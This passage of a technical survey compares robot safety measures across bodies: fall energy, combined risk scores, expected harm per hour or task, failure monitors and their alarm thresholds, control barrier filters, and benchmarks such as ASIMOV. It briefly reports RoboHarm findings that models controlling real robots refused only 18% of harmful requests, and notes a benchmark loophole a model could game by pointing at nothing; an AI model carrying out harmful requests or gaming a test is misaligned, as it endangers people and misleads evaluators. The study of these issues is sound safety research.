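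Walking speed is also a poor measure of the danger from a humanoid that falls. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 m releases about 410 J, nearly 14 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force in falls by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) added padding that reduced the area of the robot under more than 10 MPa of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 cm².

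Both results are about protecting the robot when it hits the ground. A pressure of 10 MPa is 1,000 N/cm², more than four times the ISO limit for even a brief impact on the breastbone, so a fall gentle enough for the robot could still badly injure a person underneath it. The person may also fall, and the energy of the first contact doesn't account for injuries from hitting the ground. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes research that predicted severe head injuries from this second impact.

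### Attempts at a single risk score

Some researchers have combined margin and severity into one number. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) bases its score before contact on the distance between the robot and the person. After contact, the score is the collision force divided by the permitted force, plus 1. Dividing by the limit makes forces on a hand and a chest easier to compare, and could do the same for two robots. But the added 1 ranks any contact above any near miss, so an arm that brushes someone's sleeve scores as more dangerous than one that swings past their head at full speed. This ranking makes more sense in a search for collisions than in a comparison of robots.

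Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, give each object or person near a robot a continuous score based on kinetic energy, the energy of a possible fall, sharpness and heat. For each factor, they multiply the severity by a measure of how likely the robot is to encounter it on its route. They then combine the four results r as

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

In their tests, 50 sharp objects scored 0.709 on average, and 50 rounded or blunt ones scored 0.576. The score was far from proportional to kinetic energy. When a simulated robot passed an obstacle at requested speeds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s, the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although kinetic energy at 0.8 m/s is 16 times that at 0.2 m/s. However, the robot also took a wider path when it went faster.

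The score would need changes before it could be used to compare robots. Its kinetic term includes the mass of the object or person but not the robot's, so a 20 kg robot and a 2,000 kg vehicle approaching the same pedestrian at the same speed would get the same kinetic severity. Zheng and colleagues also assign 0.25 to any factor without evidence, so an object with no evidence for any of the four factors would score 0.68, almost as much as the average sharp object. This caution is reasonable when one robot is choosing a path, but on a shared scale, a robot with poor sensors would seem to work in a more dangerous place.

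*DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to a shared measure on real robots. The team drove a 75 kg Husky and a 470 kg Warthog for a total of 14.7 km on six kinds of terrain. They plotted both vehicles on one risk chart, using kinetic energy as a proxy for severity and the gap between commanded and actual motion as a proxy for likelihood.

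At their top speeds in the tests, the larger Warthog (5 m/s) had about 157 times as much kinetic energy as the Husky (1 m/s). The Warthog's motion was also harder to predict than the Husky's on equivalent terrain, and driving it fast was riskier on ice than on asphalt. Mud made the Husky's forward motion less predictable, and turning in mud nearly stalled its wheels.

The chart's ranking of the two vehicles seems right, but Samson and colleagues did not check it against collisions or injuries. A vehicle can also move exactly as commanded and still hit someone its sensors missed. Both robots have four wheels and turn by skidding, so the experiment covers two sizes of one kind of robot. No published work seems to have placed an arm, a drone and a car on one risk scale and checked the ranking against actual harm.

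### Expected injury per hour or per task

*Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) defines risk as expected loss, the frequency of incidents multiplied by their severity. Applied to robots, this would give a common unit:

H = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …

Each λ is the number of injuries of one kind per hour, and each s is the weight given to that kind of injury. The weights involve a value judgement, but they can be based on existing figures. The US Department of Transportation has counted a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593 when comparing the costs and benefits of safety rules.

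Drone regulation already relies on a similar calculation. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and each crash sweeps across 6 m² of ground. Over an area with 500 people per square kilometre, it would hit an average of 0.3 people per million flight hours if nobody had shelter. SORA aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

The ranking of robots depends heavily on the unit of exposure. The figures below are invented, but they use the US weights.

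| | Arm | Delivery van |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | One minor injury per 10,000 hours | One serious injury per million hours |
| Weighted harm per million hours | 0.30 deaths | 0.11 deaths |
| Tasks per hour | 600 items picked | 10 parcels delivered |
| Weighted harm per billion tasks | 0.5 deaths | 10.5 deaths |

The arm is almost three times as dangerous per hour, but the van is 21 times as dangerous per task. A factory manager deciding how long people should work beside the arm needs the hourly figure, while someone choosing between two ways of delivering a parcel needs the figure per task. Neither figure gives the risk to one person, because the arm's risk falls mainly on a few workers and the van's is spread over thousands of pedestrians.

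Current methods often record exposure only roughly. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) includes a risk estimate for an orchard robot that gives exposure the same rating, "frequent to continuous", for tests with people within 30 m and for commercial use, when several people may be in the orchard at harvest. To calculate expected harm, the developers would need to know the hours of operation, the number of people nearby and how close they came.

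If a robot causes no serious injuries in N hours of operation, the 95% upper limit on its injury rate is about 3/N per hour, assuming that injuries are independent. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 100 humanoids, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to reach that total, and software updates would probably make the early data obsolete well before then. Margins are useful because near misses are more common than injuries, but someone has to show for each kind of robot how often a near miss of a given size leads to harm.

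An average also hides rare disasters. With the US weights, 1,000 minor injuries count as much as three deaths. The 2022 work on workplace risk mentions measures from finance that focus on the worst outcomes, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Estimating these measures takes even more data.

Some robots can hurt people without touching them. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. The harmful event is a person being in a high-risk zone around the robot while the light is on. This could happen while the robot is standing still, with no kinetic energy and no chance of a collision. A time to collision or a contact-force limit can't account for burns to the skin or eyes, but expected injury per hour can if someone records them.

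Other harms are harder to count as injuries. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) includes psychological and consequential hazards alongside physical ones. For example, a delivery robot that blocks a dropped kerb might force a wheelchair user into the road, where a car hits them. The robot's log would show a safe stop and no contact with anyone.

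A common unit would also not determine how much risk is acceptable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explicitly assumes no common level of acceptable risk across robot bodies and uses. People may reasonably accept more danger from a drone carrying a defibrillator than from one carrying a pizza, even if the two drones are identical.

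## Moving failure monitors and safety filters to a new robot

While a robot is running, a monitor uses a risk score to decide when to raise an alarm, and a safety filter uses it to decide when to change the robot's command. Both depend on numbers that engineers chose for a particular robot, such as the score that triggers an alarm or the highest speed allowed near an obstacle. Engineers who move a monitor or filter to a new kind of robot have to work out which of those numbers still apply.

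### Monitors that use a policy's activations

A learned policy passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer of its network to the next. A monitor can learn to recognize failures from these activations, but they are specific to that network. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared failure monitors on four policies, using activations of 4,096 numbers for OpenVLA, 1,024 for π0 and π0.5, and 3,072 for Fast-WAM. A monitor built for one length can't accept another, and even activations of the same length can mean different things in different networks.

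*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor intended to give activations a meaning that people can read. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It gives a feature a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", only if the name is true at least 90% of the time that the feature is active. The name must also pass this test on recordings that were not used to choose it.

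The alarm score is a weighted sum of how long each named feature has been active and how often it has switched on and off, so an engineer can see which features raised it. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, MIND can trace the error to the policy's decision to close too early, which a video alone would not show.

The usual measure of such a monitor is AUROC, the chance that it gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

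| Policy | Robot | AUROC | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated arm, three sets of tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 3 to 5% |
| π0.5 | Simulated arm, four tasks | 0.991 | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA | Simulated two-armed robot, two tasks | 0.58 and 0.72 | 4% and 2% |
| π0.5 | Real Franka arm with a robotic hand, two tasks | 0.70 and 0.60 | 13% and 0% |

On the real arm, the results are too uncertain to show whether the monitor does better than guessing. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the recordings contain little data on failure for the monitor to learn from. Another version of the monitor, which Ahmed and colleagues chose before fitting anything, did better on one of the two tasks, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

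The table includes several robots, but it doesn't show a monitor being transferred from one to another. Ahmed and colleagues fitted new features for each policy, so only the method carried over. A feature with the same name can have a different effect in another network. When they forced a movement feature to stay on in OpenVLA, the arm usually moved in the direction the feature was named for. In π0.5, forcing the feature for one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, so the feature controlled movement along the expected axis but with the opposite sign.

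### Monitors that use actions

A monitor can instead check the actions a network proposes, without looking inside the network. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and for departures from normal task progress, and neither check requires examples of failure. One of these monitors, STAC, compares plans that overlap in time. If a robot planned to reach to the left of a cup and a moment later plans to reach to the right, it may be about to fail.

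This kind of monitor works with any policy that produces suitable actions, but not all policies do. Liu and colleagues could not run STAC on OpenVLA because it outputs only one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping plans to compare. The normal amount of disagreement between plans also depends on the robot's body. A 2 cm change in where a gripper will go may be harmless, but the same change in where a humanoid puts its foot could matter a great deal.

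Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, combines camera images with the robot's proposed actions. Its detector scores the current image. Its predictor uses the image and the proposed actions to estimate what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after the robot carries out those actions. ReAP scores this predicted summary the same way as a real one, and raises an alarm if either score is too high.

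Liu and colleagues measured performance as the average of two numbers. The first is how early the monitor catches failures, from 1 for an immediate alarm to 0 for a missed failure. The second is the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run, so a useful monitor must score above 0.5.

| Test | ReAP's score |
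|---|---|
| Four simulated combinations of policy and tasks, with training on each | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| OpenVLA, with training on the same tasks | 0.701 |
| OpenVLA, on three tasks left out of training | 0.568 |
| Trained on π0's runs, tested on OpenVLA | 0.629 |
| π0, with training on its own runs | 0.780 |
| Trained on OpenVLA's runs, tested on π0 | 0.746 |

New tasks were the hardest test. ReAP scored 0.568, only slightly above 0.5 and close to the best competing monitor's 0.556, even though Liu and colleagues made the test easier by using successful runs of the new tasks to set the alarm threshold. Changing the policy reduced performance less, probably because the simulated arm, the cameras and the tasks stayed the same.

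None of these tests changed the robot. Changing it would probably affect the predictor more than the detector. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's score fell from 0.683 to 0.618. The predictor therefore relies on what the commands mean, and a robot that uses joint angles instead of gripper movements would give it commands it had never learned to interpret. The detector needs only images, but Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each of their three tasks on a real two-armed robot, so they did not test transfer even between tasks on that robot.

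### Monitors that only watch

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only the task instruction and camera images while running. It reports the current stage of the task, the probability of failure and whether the robot has finished. Because it has no connection to the policy, the same program could monitor a robot that uses a VLA policy or conventional software.

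RoboMonitor first learned from 25 hours of recordings of two kinds of robot, which included joint states and commands as well as video. It learned to predict what the cameras would show after a series of commands, and to infer which commands had led from one view to another. It then learned from a much smaller set of labeled runs to recognize stages and failures.

With 52 labeled runs, RoboMonitor identified the stage of the task correctly 93.1% of the time. It was worse at recognizing failures. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks failures above normal moments, was 45.9%, compared with 59.4% for Robometer, a model originally trained to judge task progress. With 100 labeled runs, RoboMonitor scored 72.0% and Robometer 67.7%. Using RoboMonitor on a new robot will therefore probably require more labeled runs for detecting failures than for identifying the task stage.

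RoboMonitor also triggered recoveries on two real UR7e arms packing reels of components. It detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials, and 13 of the 15 recoveries it triggered succeeded. There were no false triggers, but 40 trials are too few to rule out false triggers in up to 7% of trials. Each judgement took about 0.2 s, a delay that would matter far more for a car than for a slow arm.

RoboMonitor is weaker evidence for transfer between bodies than its use of a humanoid in one of four test tasks suggests. The humanoid task supplied 13 of the 52 labeled runs, and 26 of the 100. The published accuracy figures are averages over all four tasks, so they don't show how well the monitor did on the humanoid.

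A monitor that uses only camera images still depends on the robot's body, because the camera's position and the robot's appearance in the image differ between robots. These differences may matter less than a change in the command format, but nobody has measured that here.

| Monitor | New task | New policy | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Yes, with OpenVLA | Only after refitting | Only after refitting |
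| ReAP | Yes | Yes, between two policies | No |
| RoboMonitor | No | Not measured separately | No, it had labeled runs from every robot |

### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor's score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold, and a common way to choose the threshold is conformal calibration. An engineer records n successful runs on the robot and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm target ε, the threshold is the kth smallest of these scores, where

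k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If another successful run is like these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It will be above the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%.

The argument works for any distribution of scores, but it gives no guarantee about failures. The 5% is also an average over many possible sets of 99 runs. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

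The assumption that the new run is like the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the runs would not make any set of scores more or less likely. A new body breaks this assumption because its successful runs come from a different machine, so there's no reason to expect their scores to fall evenly among the old scores.

Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is then about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If all scores are one standard deviation higher on the new robot, the threshold is only 0.64 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false alarm rate rises to about 26%. A warehouse with 200 successful runs a day would get about 52 false alarms instead of 10, and its staff would probably start to ignore them.

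A shift in the other direction is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. If the scores are one standard deviation lower, false alarms fall to 0.4%. But suppose failed runs on the old robot scored three standard deviations above successful ones on average, with the same spread, so the monitor caught 91% of them. If failed runs on the new robot also score one standard deviation lower, the monitor catches only 64%, and nobody is warned of the change.

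The scores can shift even if the monitor works equally well at every moment. A slower robot needs more time for the same task, so the monitor takes more readings per run and has more chances to produce a high one. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the detector, one with a separate threshold for each point in a run and one that controls false alarms over the whole run. On OpenVLA, the separate thresholds gave earlier alarms but lowered the overall score from 0.671 to 0.574.

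If the monitor's scores have simply shifted on the new robot, an engineer can fix this by recording 99 successful runs on that robot and recalculating the threshold. The method needs at least 19 successful runs for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Recalibration can't help if failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

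### Recalibrating after deployment

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found that a change of task or policy can make a failure monitor less accurate. They used recordings of small SO-101 arms running four VLA policies. An ordinary monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained on. This fell to 0.536 when both the task and the version of the policy changed.

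The paper's own monitor, SFF, keeps learning from whether each run succeeded. It refits only the 130 weights in the network's last layer. While there are few results to learn from, a penalty keeps these weights close to their original values.

The threshold changes separately, and only after successful runs. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, it rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run without one. The changes cancel out at the target rate, when there are nine successful runs without an alarm for every false alarm. This works even if the scores shift, so it doesn't require exchangeability.

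Its guarantee becomes useful only after many successful runs. After N successes, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, which would allow a rate of 31% with a 10% target. In simulation, the overall rate was much lower, at 8 to 9%, but it rose to between 19 and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

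On the 434 recorded runs of real arms, SFF reached an average AUROC of 0.656 after a switch, compared with 0.613 for a monitor that started from scratch on the new task and 0.536 for the monitor that stopped learning. In the first ten runs after a switch, SFF and the monitor that stopped learning both scored 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and that monitor scored 0.51.

These tests changed the task and the policy, but each stream of runs came from the same kind of arm. Jadhav and colleagues chose SFF's learning settings on LIBERO's simulated arm and used them unchanged on the SO-101s. However, they started each monitor from ten runs on the real arm instead of transferring its weights. There were also too few runs for calibration to set a 10% threshold, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown.

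Learning from results is a reasonable way to adapt a monitor to a new arm that sorts blocks. It's much less attractive for a humanoid, because the monitor is least reliable in the first 20 or so runs and needs examples of failures to improve. If those failures are falls, the robot may damage itself or hurt someone before the monitor becomes useful. Engineers could collect the early failures in simulation or with the robot on a safety harness, but the conditions would again differ from normal use.

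Stopping the robot after an alarm also deprives the monitor of a result it needs to learn from, because nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed. SFF assumes that the monitor never stops the robot, so every run continues to its end. Jadhav and colleagues examined missing results only by replaying recordings.

### A speed limit from a shared model

A safety filter needs a safety limit and a model of how commands affect the robot's distance from it. It doesn't have to predict whether a task will fail. Engineers often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe.

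The simplest useful model treats the robot as a point that moves straight toward an obstacle at exactly the speed v that the filter allows. If d is the distance to the obstacle, then d' = −v. If the robot must stay at least d_min away, the natural choice is

h = d − d_min

The filter lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

h' ≥ −αh

Here α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance. Since d_min is constant, h' is also −v, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

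v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With d = 2 m, d_min = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the limit is 1.5 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit approaches d_min but never crosses it, because h decays exponentially.

The filter's derivation doesn't depend on whether the robot has wheels or legs, but the robot must accept a speed command and slow down fast enough to stay within the speed limit, which falls as the robot gets closer. At the limit, v = αh, so the required deceleration is αv, which is 1.5 m/s² in the example.

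A cart that can brake at 3 m/s² can follow the limit, but a walking robot that can slow down at only 0.5 m/s² can't. From 1.5 m/s, the walking robot needs at least 2.25 m to stop and has only 2 m. Even if it brakes as hard as possible, it will hit the obstacle at 0.5 m/s, although the filter never allowed a speed that was unsafe according to the filter's model.

The remedy is to choose α for each robot. If a robot has top speed v_max and maximum deceleration a, then α must be at most a/v_max.

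| | Cart | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration it can achieve | 3 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Largest safe α | 2 per second | 0.33 per second |
| Distance from the obstacle at which it starts to slow down | 1.25 m | 5 m |
| Speed allowed at 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

Both robots can use the same formula, but the walking robot needs an α six times smaller. It must also detect the obstacle from four times as far away, so a sensor that works for the cart may have too short a range for the walking robot.

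### Filters on drones, legged robots and humanoids

In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2022), Tamas Molnar and colleagues built on this division between a simple shared model and a separate controller for each robot. Their filter calculates a safe velocity without a detailed model of the robot, and the robot's own controller then adjusts its motion to match that velocity. They demonstrated obstacle avoidance on a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot.

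Only the method's filter is "model-free." Molnar and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the gap between the safe velocity and the actual one starts small enough and shrinks exponentially at a rate greater than α. If a robot closes about 63% of the gap in 2 s, its rate is 0.5 per second, so α must be below 0.5. Engineers have to measure how fast the gap shrinks for each body, and this rate may change when the robot picks up a load or walks onto a wet floor.

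Gilbert Bahati, Ryan Bena and Aaron Ames took a similar approach in 2025 in more complicated surroundings. Their method turns a map of occupied space into a smooth safety function by solving Poisson's equation. They used it on real four-legged and humanoid robots among moving obstacles. The map and the equation depend little on the robot's legs, but the humanoid still needs a walking controller that can follow the filtered commands without falling.

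SHIELD, a filter that Lizhi Yang and colleagues also described in 2025, deals with that problem by learning how a robot's actual movement differs from the simple model. The researchers recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid walking under its usual controller and used the recordings to estimate these differences. The filter then allows for them when it limits the robot's speed. Another humanoid would need its own recordings, and the same G1 might need new ones after an update to its walking controller.

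The evidence of transfer is better for safety filters than for failure monitors, because researchers have run similar filters on real robots that fly and walk. Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, which show that the approach can work on several kinds of robot but not how often it fails on each. The filters are also mainly designed to avoid obstacles, and a humanoid that avoids obstacles can still fall on someone beside it.

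### A shared predictor with separate limits

In the design by Zhong and colleagues, a policy or planner proposes up to 16 short action sequences. The shared predictor uses the camera images, a description of the robot's body and each proposed sequence to estimate what will happen over the next two seconds. It rates each sequence for progress and for the risk of colliding, getting stuck or failing the task, then ranks the sequences by these ratings.

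The robot's own filter then removes any sequence that breaks one of eight rules. The rules cover collisions with obstacles, collisions between parts of the robot, joint limits, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, forbidden areas, and whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards. The last rule keeps the robot out of states it can't recover from. The robot carries out the start of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, it stops, and if necessary it backs up, looks for new options or asks a person for help.

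Zhong and colleagues use a separate safety filter instead of adding a large penalty for predicted collisions to a single score. They argue that a penalty only makes an action less preferred, so a predictor that is wrong enough could still rank a dangerous action first, but it couldn't overrule a separate filter.

They tested the parts separately in LIBERO-Long, with 600 simulated runs of each version:

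| Version | Completed the task | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 54% | 18% |
| Filter only | 55% | 4% |
| Predictor only | 59% | 9% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

Most of the safety improvement came from the filter. Adding the predictor to it reduced the number of runs with a collision from about 24 to 18, which could easily be chance. It also raised the share of tasks the robot finished from 55% to 62%, which is unlikely to be chance. The robot finished slightly more tasks using both than with the predictor alone (62% against 59%), but that difference could be chance.

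Zhong and colleagues also report that, at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of collisions, their predictor missed 14% and a simpler one missed 21%. These figures are hard to trust because the same comparison lists a miss rate of 88% for random guessing. Random guessing would raise an alarm 90% of the time at such a threshold, so it should miss only about 10% of collisions.

LIBERO-Long simulates only one kind of arm, so the predictor received the same description of the robot's body in every run and could have produced the same results without using it. Zhong and colleagues list datasets with several robots as future work.

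They did not use a real robot either, although they measured the software's speed on the kind of computer that robots carry. The filter took 14 ms. Ranking the sequences took about 590 ms, which is too slow for many control loops, so the robot can continue when a new ranking isn't ready, with the filter still checking every action.

About 3% of runs ended in a collision even with the filter on. Zhong and colleagues say the filter enforces its rules only as well as its model of the robot and the surroundings allows. They say it can miss, for example, a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance, a person who steps in after the check, or a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor doesn't detect.

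According to the paper, engineers adding a new robot need to supply its specifications and check its safe stop, but don't need to retrain the predictor. The paper also acknowledges that a new robot configuration invalidates the calibration of the predicted risks. The filter would still apply the new robot's limits, but someone would have to collect data from the robot before the risk estimates would be meaningful.

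Checking the safe stop could be the larger job. The design assumes that the robot can stop safely from every state in which it is allowed to operate. For a wheeled base, engineers can measure braking distances at different speeds, with different loads and on different floors. For a humanoid, they would have to show that it can stop without losing its balance from any point in its stride, including just after someone has bumped into it.

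## Running the same safety test on different bodies

Engineers who have shown that a wheeled base can stop safely may want to run the same test on a humanoid and compare the results. The easiest tests to reuse need no robot. The tester gives a model a description, picture or video of a situation and asks whether somebody could get hurt.

### Testing judgement without a robot

Google DeepMind has released three benchmarks of this general kind under the name ASIMOV, the first in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the benchmark's score as the share of yes-or-no safety judgements on which a model agrees with people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) also used the benchmark to compare "constitutions", or written rules for a robot's model to follow. Automatic revisions to one constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

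*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers started from US emergency-department reports and from limits like those in industrial robot standards. AI models turned this material into scenarios, videos and images. People then supplied the correct answers, and the researchers dropped items on which those people disagreed too much.

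| Part | Items | What the model has to judge | Results for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 319 | The likely injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action would help | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the best score on the effect of an action was 74% |
| Video | 287 | Whether someone is at risk, and the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about the moment by 0.75 s on average |
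| Images | 164 | Which objects a robot can handle within its stated limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The models did best on written descriptions, which robots rarely get. GPT-5's accuracy at recognizing risks was 40% lower on video than on text.

The text questions about injuries are the same for any robot. The image questions depend on the body only through a sentence in the prompt, such as one saying that each arm can lift 10 kg. A tester can easily edit that sentence to check whether a model adjusts its judgement to a new body. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both had particular trouble with limits on the shape and type of gripper.

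The video questions depend on the body in a less obvious way, because the correct answer is the last moment at which a humanoid could have helped. If a toddler is about to fall off a sofa 3 m away, a robot that moves at 1 m/s has to set off at least 3 s before the fall, while one that moves at 3 m/s can wait until 1 s before. An arm bolted to a bench across the room cannot reach the toddler, though it could still shout a warning. A model with perfect timing on these videos would therefore have the wrong timing for many other robots.

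The image questions also have a scoring loophole. The model answers by pointing at objects and breaks a limit if any of its points lands on a forbidden one, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 extra examples, and it committed fewer violations than any other model they tested. Its general pointing accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to point less.

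Even a perfect score on a fair test would show only good judgement. A robot may correctly judge that it shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child and still spill the coffee on the child while carrying it past. To act safely, it also has to detect the child, keep applying the rule during other tasks, choose a response in time and carry it out without hitting anyone.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports results from RoboHarm, in which six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but 18% in trials where they controlled a real robot. The position paper also lists eight safety abilities, from recognizing a risk to interrupting an action, and finds that existing benchmarks directly test only three of them. For example, it found no complete test of whether a robot recovers safely after something goes wrong.

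The third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to testing a robot's actions because it tests a reasoning model that supervises a VLA policy. Google DeepMind introduced it with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the supervisor refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement gives no scores for it and refers readers to a separate safety report.

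*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the supervising model beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

Google DeepMind doesn't present these results as proof that a robot is safe. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and that the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot. The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends adding hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also separates the model's judgement from the physical safety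 systems beneath it. The ASIMOV benchmarks cover the judgement, which different robots can share, so someone still has to test the physical safety systems on each body.

### Pairing the scenes

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a protocol for tests on real or simulated bodies. The tester keeps the reasoning model and the objective fixed, gives each robot a matching version of every scene, and reports the results for each robot separately. The comparison covers only tasks both robots can do. The tester must also disclose any demonstrations, training data, tools or controller changes that prepared the model for the new robot.

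Small tests are more informative when they are paired, meaning that both robots run the same scenes. Suppose a wheeled robot and a humanoid each run 100 scenes, and the wheeled robot has 4 unsafe runs while the humanoid has 10. If the robots ran different scenes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. Now suppose they ran the same scenes, and the humanoid was unsafe in the same 4 as the wheeled robot and in 6 others. If the robots were equally safe, each of those 6 scenes would be as likely to be unsafe for only the wheeled robot as for only the humanoid. The chance that all 6 would be unsafe for the same robot is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

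Comparing a model's safety on different robots requires keeping the surrounding software fixed as well as the model. Published success rates for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot arms, range from 22% to 85%, depending on the surrounding software and the test rules. A team that changed the robot and the software at once could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

Under the protocol, each robot has a "capability card" that lists its dimensions, sensors, tools, controller version and tested limits. The version matters because updating a humanoid's walking controller can change how often the robot falls, even though it looks the same.

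Pham and colleagues gave four humanoids the same 933 episodes, which comes close to this protocol for one general kind of robot. The protocol is harder to apply to robots with less in common, because testing only shared tasks removes some of the most important hazards. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, so a paired comparison with a humanoid would leave stairs out, and the humanoid could pass every scene without being tested on whether it falls down them. Each robot therefore also needs its own scenes, covering the dangerous things that only it can do.

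### What counts as the same scene

Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf during the test. The wheeled robot moves at 0.5 m/s and slows at 1 m/s². The humanoid walks at 1.5 m/s and slows at 0.5 m/s². If each robot takes 0.3 s to start slowing, the wheeled robot needs 0.28 m to stop and the humanoid needs 2.7 m.

There are at least three ways to give both robots "the same" scene:

| Version of the scene | Distance to the person, wheeled robot | Distance to the person, humanoid | What happens to the humanoid if it only brakes |
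|---|---|---|---|
| Identical geometry | 1.1 m | 1.1 m | Hits the person at 1.3 m/s |
| Scaled to the robot's width | 1.1 m | 1.65 m | Hits the person at 1.0 m/s |
| Scaled to the stopping distance | 1.1 m | 10.8 m | Stops 8.1 m short |

The wheeled robot stops 0.8 m short of the person every time, but the humanoid's result depends on what the tester keeps the same between the two tests. Scaling by width doesn't help much because stopping distance depends on speed and braking, which don't increase in proportion to a robot's size.

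Identical geometry is the right choice for deciding which robot is safer in a particular building, because the shelf positions and the size of the people don't change with the robot. Scaling to the stopping distance is better for finding out whether the planner makes equally good decisions with both bodies, because it gives both robots the same normalised braking margin (M = 4 in the last row). If the humanoid still hits the person from 10.8 m away, the cause isn't its braking ability.

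Reach causes a similar problem. A cup 60 cm away is well within the range of an arm that reaches 85 cm, but an arm that reaches 50 cm can't get to it. The tester can leave out the task, or move the cup to 35 cm for the shorter arm so that both arms use about 70% of their reach.

However, if the tester also scales the shelf above the cup, the longer arm gets extra room for its elbow. That could hide the kind of collision that *EmbodiSteer* found.

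When robots differ in height, the tester has to decide whether a low robot should be able to see what a tall one sees. A robot with its camera half a metre above the floor can't see a knife lying flat on a kitchen table. Lowering the table would test whether the model recognizes the knife, but real kitchens don't have tables that low. If the scene is left unchanged, the robot fails for a reason that matters in practice, but the failure doesn't show whether its model understands knives.

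Time is part of the scene too. Many simulators pause the world while the model thinks, and a large model can take seconds or even tens of seconds over a decision. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore asks testers to report the age of each observation:

Δt = t_effect − t_capture

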